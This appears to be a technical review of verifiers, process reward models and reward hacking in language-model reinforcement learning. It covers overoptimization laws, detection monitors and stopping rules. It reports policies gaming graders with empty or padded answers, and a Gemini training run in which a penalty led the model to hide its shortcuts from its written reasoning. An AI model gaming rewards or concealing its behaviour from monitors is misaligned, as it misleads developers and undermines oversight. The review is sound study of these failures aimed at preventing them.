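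A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.4% on programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with rewards for tests and format alone, and 58.5% when the gated reasoning score was added. The same reward model raised the average in mathematics from 48.0% to 51.5%, although about two-thirds of that gain came from solving two more problems on a 30-problem exam. The verifier behind these gains was rather weak. It identified the better reasoning trace in only 62.6% of 219 pairs.

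The gate also affects how training treats a solution that loses a root. Suppose that of four attempts to find the sum of the roots of x² = 3x, one is sound and has a reasoning score of 0.95, one loses the root 0 by dividing by x and scores 0.05, and two get the sum wrong. Without the format term, the rewards are 1.95, 1.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.47, 0.37, −0.92 and −0.92. Training still reinforces the flawed attempt, but only a quarter as strongly as the sound one, whereas with an answer key alone it would reinforce both equally.

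Gating discards the step scores of failed attempts because a policy can exploit them, whereas progress rewards use those scores because hard problems produce little else to learn from. Gating also needs a reliable way to check the result, so it suits programs and problems with known answers better than proofs.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped process reward models

The best-known argument against all of this came in January 2025 from DeepSeek, which released a leading reasoning model trained without a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

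- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

The paper says that these models are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the extra computation. It cautions that its failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work, and it gives no measurements from them. It does document reward hacking with a different kind of model, which scored helpfulness. That model's reward rose while the policy got worse at competitive programming, so DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400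 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

Later work answers the first two objections better than the third. Verifiers have worked with steps split at line breaks or at nearly arbitrary points, and automatic labels have improved greatly since Math-Shepherd. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) uses the policy's own "belief dynamics" as its signal instead of a separate step scorer. It beat a baseline that used a Skywork process reward model, with policies of both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

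The runs by Cheng and colleagues support DeepSeek on reward hacking. Changing the formula delayed the failure from training step 25 to step 270, but every run that relied on step scores alone still failed this way. Basing part of the reward on checked results has helped most, using either answers for a tenth of the problems or tests that every program must pass, though the run with doubled step rewards collapsed even with those answers. These experiments used policies of at most 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, and ran for at most about a thousand training steps, so they don't show that the fixes would hold up over ten thousand.

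DeepSeek returned to learned graders ten months later to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs, even though this meant retraining the verifier each round.

### Accurate judges can be poor trainers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested the natural approach of training with the verifier that has the best test score. They used creative writing, where no program can check the result.

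They began with pairs of stories posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had the gold judge label more pairs and used these to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Answer-only* judges learned by imitation to name the better story immediately, while *thinking* judges learned by GRPO to reason first.

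Each small judge then trained a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and an update made the chosen story more probable relative to the other. This algorithm, online direct preference optimization, needs the judge's choice but no numerical reward. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with those of other policies and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess.

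Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size on the fixed test of human-written stories, but they usually produced worse policies when used for training. The table shows the lead of the best policy trained with an answer-only judge over the best one trained with a thinking judge of the same size.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
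|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges won in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. Their average lead is 126 points, or about 67% of comparisons won. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Each setting had only one training run per judge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

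Accuracy was also misleading for comparing versions of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Using a larger judge helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With answer-only judges, the average of a 4-billion-parameter policy's five best ratings rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. The pattern was less regular for thinking judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one. In a trend fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points, and each doubling of the size of the policy it trains with a gain of 176.

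The gap may exist because the test contains stories by people, while in training the judge evaluates stories by a policy that keeps changing. Two judges with equal accuracy can also push the policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure either effect. Thinking judges may also learn reasoning that produces the right verdicts on human stories but fails elsewhere, since their training rewarded only the verdict. Policies trained by thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. This drop is a sign of overoptimization, which can happen when a policy is trained hard against a verifier.

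The result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and the gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. To check this, the researchers used a larger model as a second judge, and it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons. They call this inconclusive. It doesn't settle which policy was better, but it suggests that the gold ratings overstated the lead. Those ratings imply that the answer-only policies should have won roughly 68% of the comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with 14-billion-parameter judges. They won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The gold judge also gave high ratings to some very repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began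 with the same line.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for science questions. A policy trained with rewards from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scores answers without generating text, scored 0.643. One trained with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter generative judge scored 0.594, and the judging took more than ten times as long. But GPT-4o labeled the probe's training data and also graded the final policies, so this comparison also favors the judge trained on the grader's labels.

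ScalePRM provides contrary evidence from mathematics. Its verifier trained a better policy when it explained each step, even though it scored slightly lower on ProcessBench with explanations. The results may differ because a story contains no calculations for a critique to redo. Both are still evidence against choosing a training reward by its benchmark score alone.

A short trial run with each candidate judge is the most direct alternative. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds two measurements that take less compute: the share of rollout pairs in a group that get identical rewards, and the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, two of the six pairs are tied, but the group still provides a training signal. Low shares show that a judge gives rollouts different rewards, but not that those differences are correct. For example,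 both shares would be zero for the four equally good solutions that scored 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89.

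## What happens when a policy is pushed hard against a verifier

A verifier that picks well among a few solutions can pick badly among thousands. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. They used it to choose the best of N solutions from a policy of the same size. Accuracy rose until N reached 400 and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier.

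The verifier may have been easy to fool. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than the policy still worked well, so they suspected that it often relied on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. The turning point also depends on the verifier. The process reward model that Lightman and colleagues trained two years later kept widening its lead over majority voting as N grew to 1,860.

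The *proxy reward* is the score that a developer optimizes, and the *gold reward* is a trusted score used to measure real quality. *Overoptimization* occurs when more optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. A policy is *reward hacking* when it earns reward in ways that don't accomplish the intended task.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring overoptimization takes far more trusted judgments than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's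 answers.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. The gain in gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

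The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the rise turns into a fall. Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Here is an illustrative case with β = 0.2α.

| Solutions (N) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90α |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18α |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25α |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1.14α |

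The first hundred solutions bring 94% of the largest possible gain. Sampling 100,000 solutions instead of 1,400 takes about seventy times as much computation and makes the result 9% worse. The loss is mild because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can move the policy much further from where it started. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

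The best-of-N formula is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported, since its slope is infinite at d = 0 and it probably fails for very small changes to the policy. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

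Larger proxy models were harder to overoptimize, and β fell as the proxy grew for both methods. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so a larger proxy made the gold reward peak later and higher. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, the policy can move 2.7 times as far before the gold reward starts to fall.

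The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy, which started from a better position, gained less. This comparison covers only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early.

Why does the gold reward fall at all, instead of levelling off? Random noise in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score x̂ is then

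$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average and one that scores 4 is worth 2, so choosing higher-scoring answers always helps. The true value falls only if the errors grow as the answers become more unusual. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better from examples in which they were, and then score a policy's answers that are longer than any of those examples. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind are mostly responsible for β.

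They also warn that the formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their own policies were GPT-3 models, which were too weak to do this.

### What more labels buy

More labels gave better gold rewards in the same experiments, but the researchers found no clean formula for how much better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain scales roughly as

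$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument starts from a simple picture in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about any others. The most anyone can do with the labels is to choose the best of the labelled answers that suit the prompt. The best of m such draws lies at most σ√(2 log m) above the average, so the gain can grow only with the square root of a logarithm. The divergence budget imposes a limit of its own, σ√(2K). Writing p for the chance that a given answer suits the prompt, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain Δ satisfies

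$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

They also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and M are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result.

Developers soon gain very little from adding more labels of the same kind. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%, and doubling the 300,000 adds less than 3%. Doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Extra labels also don't help if K is the smaller term, so the divergence budget should grow in proportion to log M. Growing it faster than that risks overoptimization.

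The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fitted about equally well for that proxy. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than plain log M.

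The diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less so. The tests used best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy. The proof assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing the rewards. A developer who keeps labelling the current policy's most successful tricks breaks that assumption and may get much more from each label.

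### High step scores and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether verifiers of reasoning are safer than models of human preference, given that a step of mathematics is either valid or invalid. They had already found gaps in two process reward models by editing solutions. For this test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with step scores as the only reward.

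With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%.

To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Solutions from the original policy scored 0.246 on average, and those from the trained policy scored 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472, so 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) came from style. The other 57% survived the change of wording, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning, because the policy still couldn't solve the problems.

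The second verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen team, failed faster. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model checks for the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward, so a response that attempts no mathematics contains no error to lower its reward. The policies that Cheng and colleagues trained on minimum scores failed in a similar way, by answering with "Thank you".

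The problems were far too hard for this policy, so it rarely produced a correct solution for the verifier to reinforce. A stronger policy might have learned more mathematics before it found the exploits. The runs still show that a process reward model can give its highest scores to worthless work. In the same paper, direct searches for text that inflates scores succeeded against some process reward models and failed against others.

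### Training against an exact reward

When the gold reward is a model, some of the apparent damage may come from that model's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation.

The task is to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The system applies a list of rules to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision. For example, if a rule blocks any request that sends a password to an outside domain, the password and the outside domain are enough to determine the decision, and the user's role is irrelevant.

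The policy writes an explanation that cites some features. Its true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score, which balances the two, is 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways. They measured the selection error of the damaged versions, which is the chance of selecting the worse of two explanations. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against them for 150 steps. The policy's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

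| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads which features the explanation cites | 0.043 | 0.821 |
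| 15% noise | The same, more often | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | The same, more often still | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the current rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model decides which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The runs ended in four ways. The first was padding, where the policy went from citing five or six features to about eight. The full set of features always determines the decision, so the sufficiency verifier can't penalise an explanation for citing all of them. It scored explanations at 0.940 when their true reward was 0.667. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.

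With the outcome-only verifier, 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group got the same reward.

Noise weakened the signal, and the damage grew with the amount of noise. At 15% noise, it was as large as the damage from padding. A developer would get more warning of the damage from noise, because the noisy verifier's scores were lower than the true reward and made the run look even worse than it was, whereas the sufficiency verifier made a failing run look excellent.

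The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm. They got the level of the reward wrong but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. The researchers had informally expected the policy to hack the language-model judge, which seemed generous at first. The judge's selection error predicted that this would not happen, and the policy ended level with the exact controls.

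They summarize the results with a formula. If s is the selection error on the training rules and u is the share of training steps that carry any signal, the loss of true reward is about

$$\text{damage} \approx b\,s\,u$$

where b is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations above their true reward on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, an optimistic verifier costs 0.22 and a pessimistic one 0.09. An optimistic verifier gives the policy something wrong to aim for, while a pessimistic one withholds some of the credit for good work.

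The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, a second model and several other changes, and saw the same four outcomes. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, although in three the damage was within two standard errors of zero. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm for the same selection error, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 in the first experiment, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.0 to 10.5.

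The amount of damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The new values of b were 0.57 and 0.18, less than a third of the old ones. Changing the number of trainable parameters or the numerical precision didn't account for the gap. Damage did rise, from almost none to 0.087, when the policy started out better at the task. That is a worrying sign for more capable policies, but the researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Selection error therefore helps predict what kind of trouble a verifier will cause, but it is much less useful for estimating the amount.

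The padding also carried over to real access rules that the policy had never seen. It didn't show in the F1 score there, because citing nearly everything happens to score well on those rules. The padded explanations had the best F1 of any version, even though their precision tied for the lowest.

### Weak and strong graders with a rubric

For open-ended questions, many developers now write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model check which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and scientific questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers, but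 its grades were not used in training.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria the grader had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

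These figures are much worse than an ordinary test of the graders would suggest. Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria, judged against a majority of the panel. Part of the difference is built into the measure, because a criterion that the grader credits at random will often show up as newly credited. But that can't easily explain the rise during training, when a growing share of what the policy learned was how to get credit it hadn't earned. The pattern was the same with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

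The exploits relied on ordinary grading mistakes. In about a third, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In most of the rest, it accepted an answer that was about the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak grader made about seven times as many.

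The rubric itself was a second problem, and a stronger grader did not fix it. After the policy was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the models on the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

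Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, which give about 90% of their weight to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than to list every way an answer can go wrong. Under these rubrics, the policy learned to write longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones.

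On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving. This supports using strong graders, but it doesn't establish that the answers got better overall, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics that mostly reward content. Each setting had only one training run, and the models on the panel may miss the same flaws as the graders.

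### The dispute over verifier errors

Some researchers argue that moderate verifier errors hardly matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) covers both sides of the debate and cites two studies that support this view. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that noise of up to 20% left the validation reward within one point of clean training. Rad and colleagues found that noise changed how long training took but not where it ended, as long as the verifier accepted right answers more often than wrong ones.

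A short calculation shows why this can be true. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, entirely at random. A policy that is right with probability q then earns an average reward of

$$f + q\,(t - f)$$

A policy's expected reward rises with q, its chance of being right, whenever the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer (t) than a wrong one (f). With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a policy that is right 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.41, and one that is right 80% of the time has 0.76. The verifier's errors weaken the incentive to be right, but the policy still gets more reward for being right more often.

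Now suppose the verifier has the same average error rates but always accepts one kind of wrong answer. A policy that always produces this kind earns a reward of 1.0, more than the 0.9 a perfect solver earns. On the other side of the dispute, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could delay training, hold it at a plateau or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate didn't determine which. Both groups can be right, because they studied different kinds of errors. A learned verifier is bound to make some systematic errors, since it gives similar scores to similar text.

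Even random errors do harm when each solution has enough of them. In the access-control experiments, 15% noise in reading each of ten features corrupted about 80% of the attempts. Small error rates add up in the same way when a step scorer grades a long solution.

Li and colleagues studied what determines whether a policy learns to exploit a verifier's systematic error. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

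Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16.0%, but results varied so much between runs that the average change was within the error bar. The contrast was far larger with GRPO: the share of wrong answers fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by about 66 when all had the same one.

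This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. When the verifier for one problem accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more probable on every problem, and a rejection makes it less probable. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one problem, the rejections on the other 63 outweigh that acceptance. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared.

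Theory supplies the neutral case between these two. A policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the original policy. Two answers with the same reward keep their original odds. If the original policy gave the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 10% of the time, the ratio stays at four to one however hard the developer optimizes. The policy then inherits its exploits without amplifying them. Real training takes a different path, in small steps on shared parameters, and can end on either side.

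Two corrections to a verifier can remove the same number of errors but lead to different accuracy after training. In one comparison, the first correction removed errors on a shared wrong answer, and the second removed errors scattered across different wrong answers. Accuracy after training was 8 percentage points higher with the first correction than with the second, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate.

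Li and colleagues hypothesize that earlier studies disagree because they lie at different points on this scale, but they haven't tested this on language models. The shared error they study is also a single identical answer, whereas a large model's habits are more varied. If the result does extend to methods, the choice of training problems matters. For example, dividing x² = 3x by x loses the solution 0, so a model that does this still gets the right sum of the solutions but the wrong product. Training against an answer key on mostly sums would then reinforce the habit, while including a good number of products would discourage it.

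### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A policy can also exploit a penalty meant to discourage a behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

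A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. Someone who read only that reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A process reward model has the same problem, because it scores only the steps the policy writes down. If "divide both sides by x" gets a low score, the policy can stop dividing by x, or it can leave that step out and go straight from x² = 3x to "so x = 3".

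## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

The reward rises during training whether the policy is solving more problems or fooling the verifier more often. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't tell which is happening, even from a complete log of the run. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 solutions. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all of them are right or 300 are wrong, so the policy goes through the same updates and the log is the same. An alarm based on that log would go off equally often in both cases.

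The proof allows for every possible definition of a right answer, but developers can usually rule some out. They don't need a second verifier to see that "Happy Birthday" doesn't solve a math problem. The evidence of exploitation still has to come from outside the verifier, either from another grader or from someone who reads the solutions.

### Before the run

The first step is to collect probe solutions of known quality and have the verifier score them. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six probe explanations for each of 60 access requests: one faithful, one partial, one padded, one with no reasons, one with the wrong decision and one that cited only irrelevant features.

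This test measures the selection error and the signed gap, which is the verifier's score minus the true score, averaged over the probes. A positive gap means the verifier over-scores. For example, a padded explanation with a true score of 0.55 that receives 1.0 contributes +0.45. Arunkumar and colleagues advise erring on the strict side because over-scoring did more damage than under-scoring in their training runs.

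The sign of the gap between a judge's score and the true score can mislead on its own. In one study, a language-model judge gave the untrained policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, yet training against it went well. On the probes, the judge slightly under-scored (−0.067) and ranked most pairs correctly. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels over-scoring that applies equally to every solution but not over-scoring specific to padded solutions, so it makes sense to report the gap separately for each type of probe.

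The probes should include very good solutions too. *Chasing the Tail*, a paper on rubric rewards, traces overoptimization to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where the reward fails to separate excellent answers from great ones. An untrained policy rarely produces such answers, so *Chasing the Tail* takes them from stronger models or rewrites.

A short pilot run then shows how often every rollout in a group gets the same reward. Such groups provide no learning signal, but the policy may still change. In one of the access-control runs, the reward stayed at its maximum while the policy ended 0.094 below the exact-reward control, about the same drop as padding caused in a comparable run.

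### During the run

The most useful monitor is a panel of graders that never supply the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models from different companies grade answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used a single outside grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, every 20 steps. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward, so using it to grade every rollout was too expensive.

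In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and tested it on separate medical questions. The scores given by both graders, Claude and GPT-4o-mini, rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72% while Claude's fell, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

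The direction of the two curves matters more than the distance between them. A panel that is always ten points too harsh lowers its whole curve but can't make a rising curve turn down. A panel whose mistakes change with the policy's style could, which is one reason to collect some trusted labels as well. At least one panel member should also judge answers without the rubric, since the medical policy looked better with the rubric but worse without it.

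Trusted labels can come from experts, or from problems with exact answers that the developer keeps out of training. A small sample is enough to notice a common exploit. If 5% of accepted solutions are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Each check needs a new sample, because an old one won't contain exploits that the model has learned since.

Surface signs of exploitation take almost no compute to measure, so a developer can track them at every step. The obvious one is length. Late in the science run that had no remedy, every answer that Yang and colleagues collected hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. But length misses some padding. When the access-control policy learned to pad, the number of features it cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6 in one run while its explanations shrank from 68 words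 to 58. A count of whatever the verifier rewards, such as cited reasons or solution steps, is a better measure. The share of answers with the same opening is also worth tracking, since several of the failed policies described earlier had settled on one sentence.

Mahmoud and colleagues add a measure that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and compute the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, averaged per token, is the "self-internalization gap". It closes as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop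 training. The pattern also held for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Moya and colleagues argue that a measure computed from the policy alone can't be reliable in every case, which makes this one better as a supplement to the panel than as a replacement.

### When to stop

The researchers located these peaks after the runs had ended. Someone in the middle of a run needs a rule, and the evidence suggests one like this:

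1. Save a checkpoint at every panel evaluation.
2. If the panel's score stays below its best for three evaluations in a row while the training reward holds or rises, stop and return to the best checkpoint.
3. Pause immediately if accuracy on trusted labels drops clearly, if most answers share an opening or template, or if the reward reaches its maximum. Read a sample of solutions before going on.

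The number three is arbitrary, but the rule requires more than one low score because a single one may be noise. The third rule covers failures that happen too fast for the second to catch. One policy trained on summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, about when a panel would first be grading.

### A perfect verifier with a falling score

Developers may also want to check whether the verifier itself is getting worse. If they measure how well each of its components separates successful solutions from failed ones, a component can seem to deteriorate just because the policy has improved. Suppose a solution succeeds only if its algebra is right and it answers the question asked, and one component checks the algebra. Once the policy has mastered algebra, nearly all its remaining failures come from misreading the question. The algebra component correctly passes these solutions, so it separates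 successes from failures poorly even though it checks algebra as well as before.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, call this "on-policy audit collapse". The rating they study is the AUROC, the chance that the component scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. If q is the share of failures that already meet the component's condition, then

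$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

A_own is the component's rating on solutions that fail by breaking its condition. A_cross is its rating on solutions that meet its condition but fail for another reason. A perfect component has A_own = 1. It gives the second group the same score as correct solutions, so A_cross is 0.5 and the total is 1 − q/2.

In one experiment, a policy had to solve GSM8K problems and box each answer. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98% and the success rate from 30% to 65%. As a result, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the format checker's rating fell from 0.92 to 0.52, even though it made no errors.

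A low rating doesn't show that the component is fine, either. A rating of 0.92 means A_own is at least 0.90 when q is 0.16, but a rating of 0.52 is compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1 when q is 0.96. The worse of two components can even get the higher rating. In a simplified engine-design task, a perfect feasibility checker got 0.515, while a learned one that made mistakes got 0.532 because its scores happened to carry some information about the other requirement.

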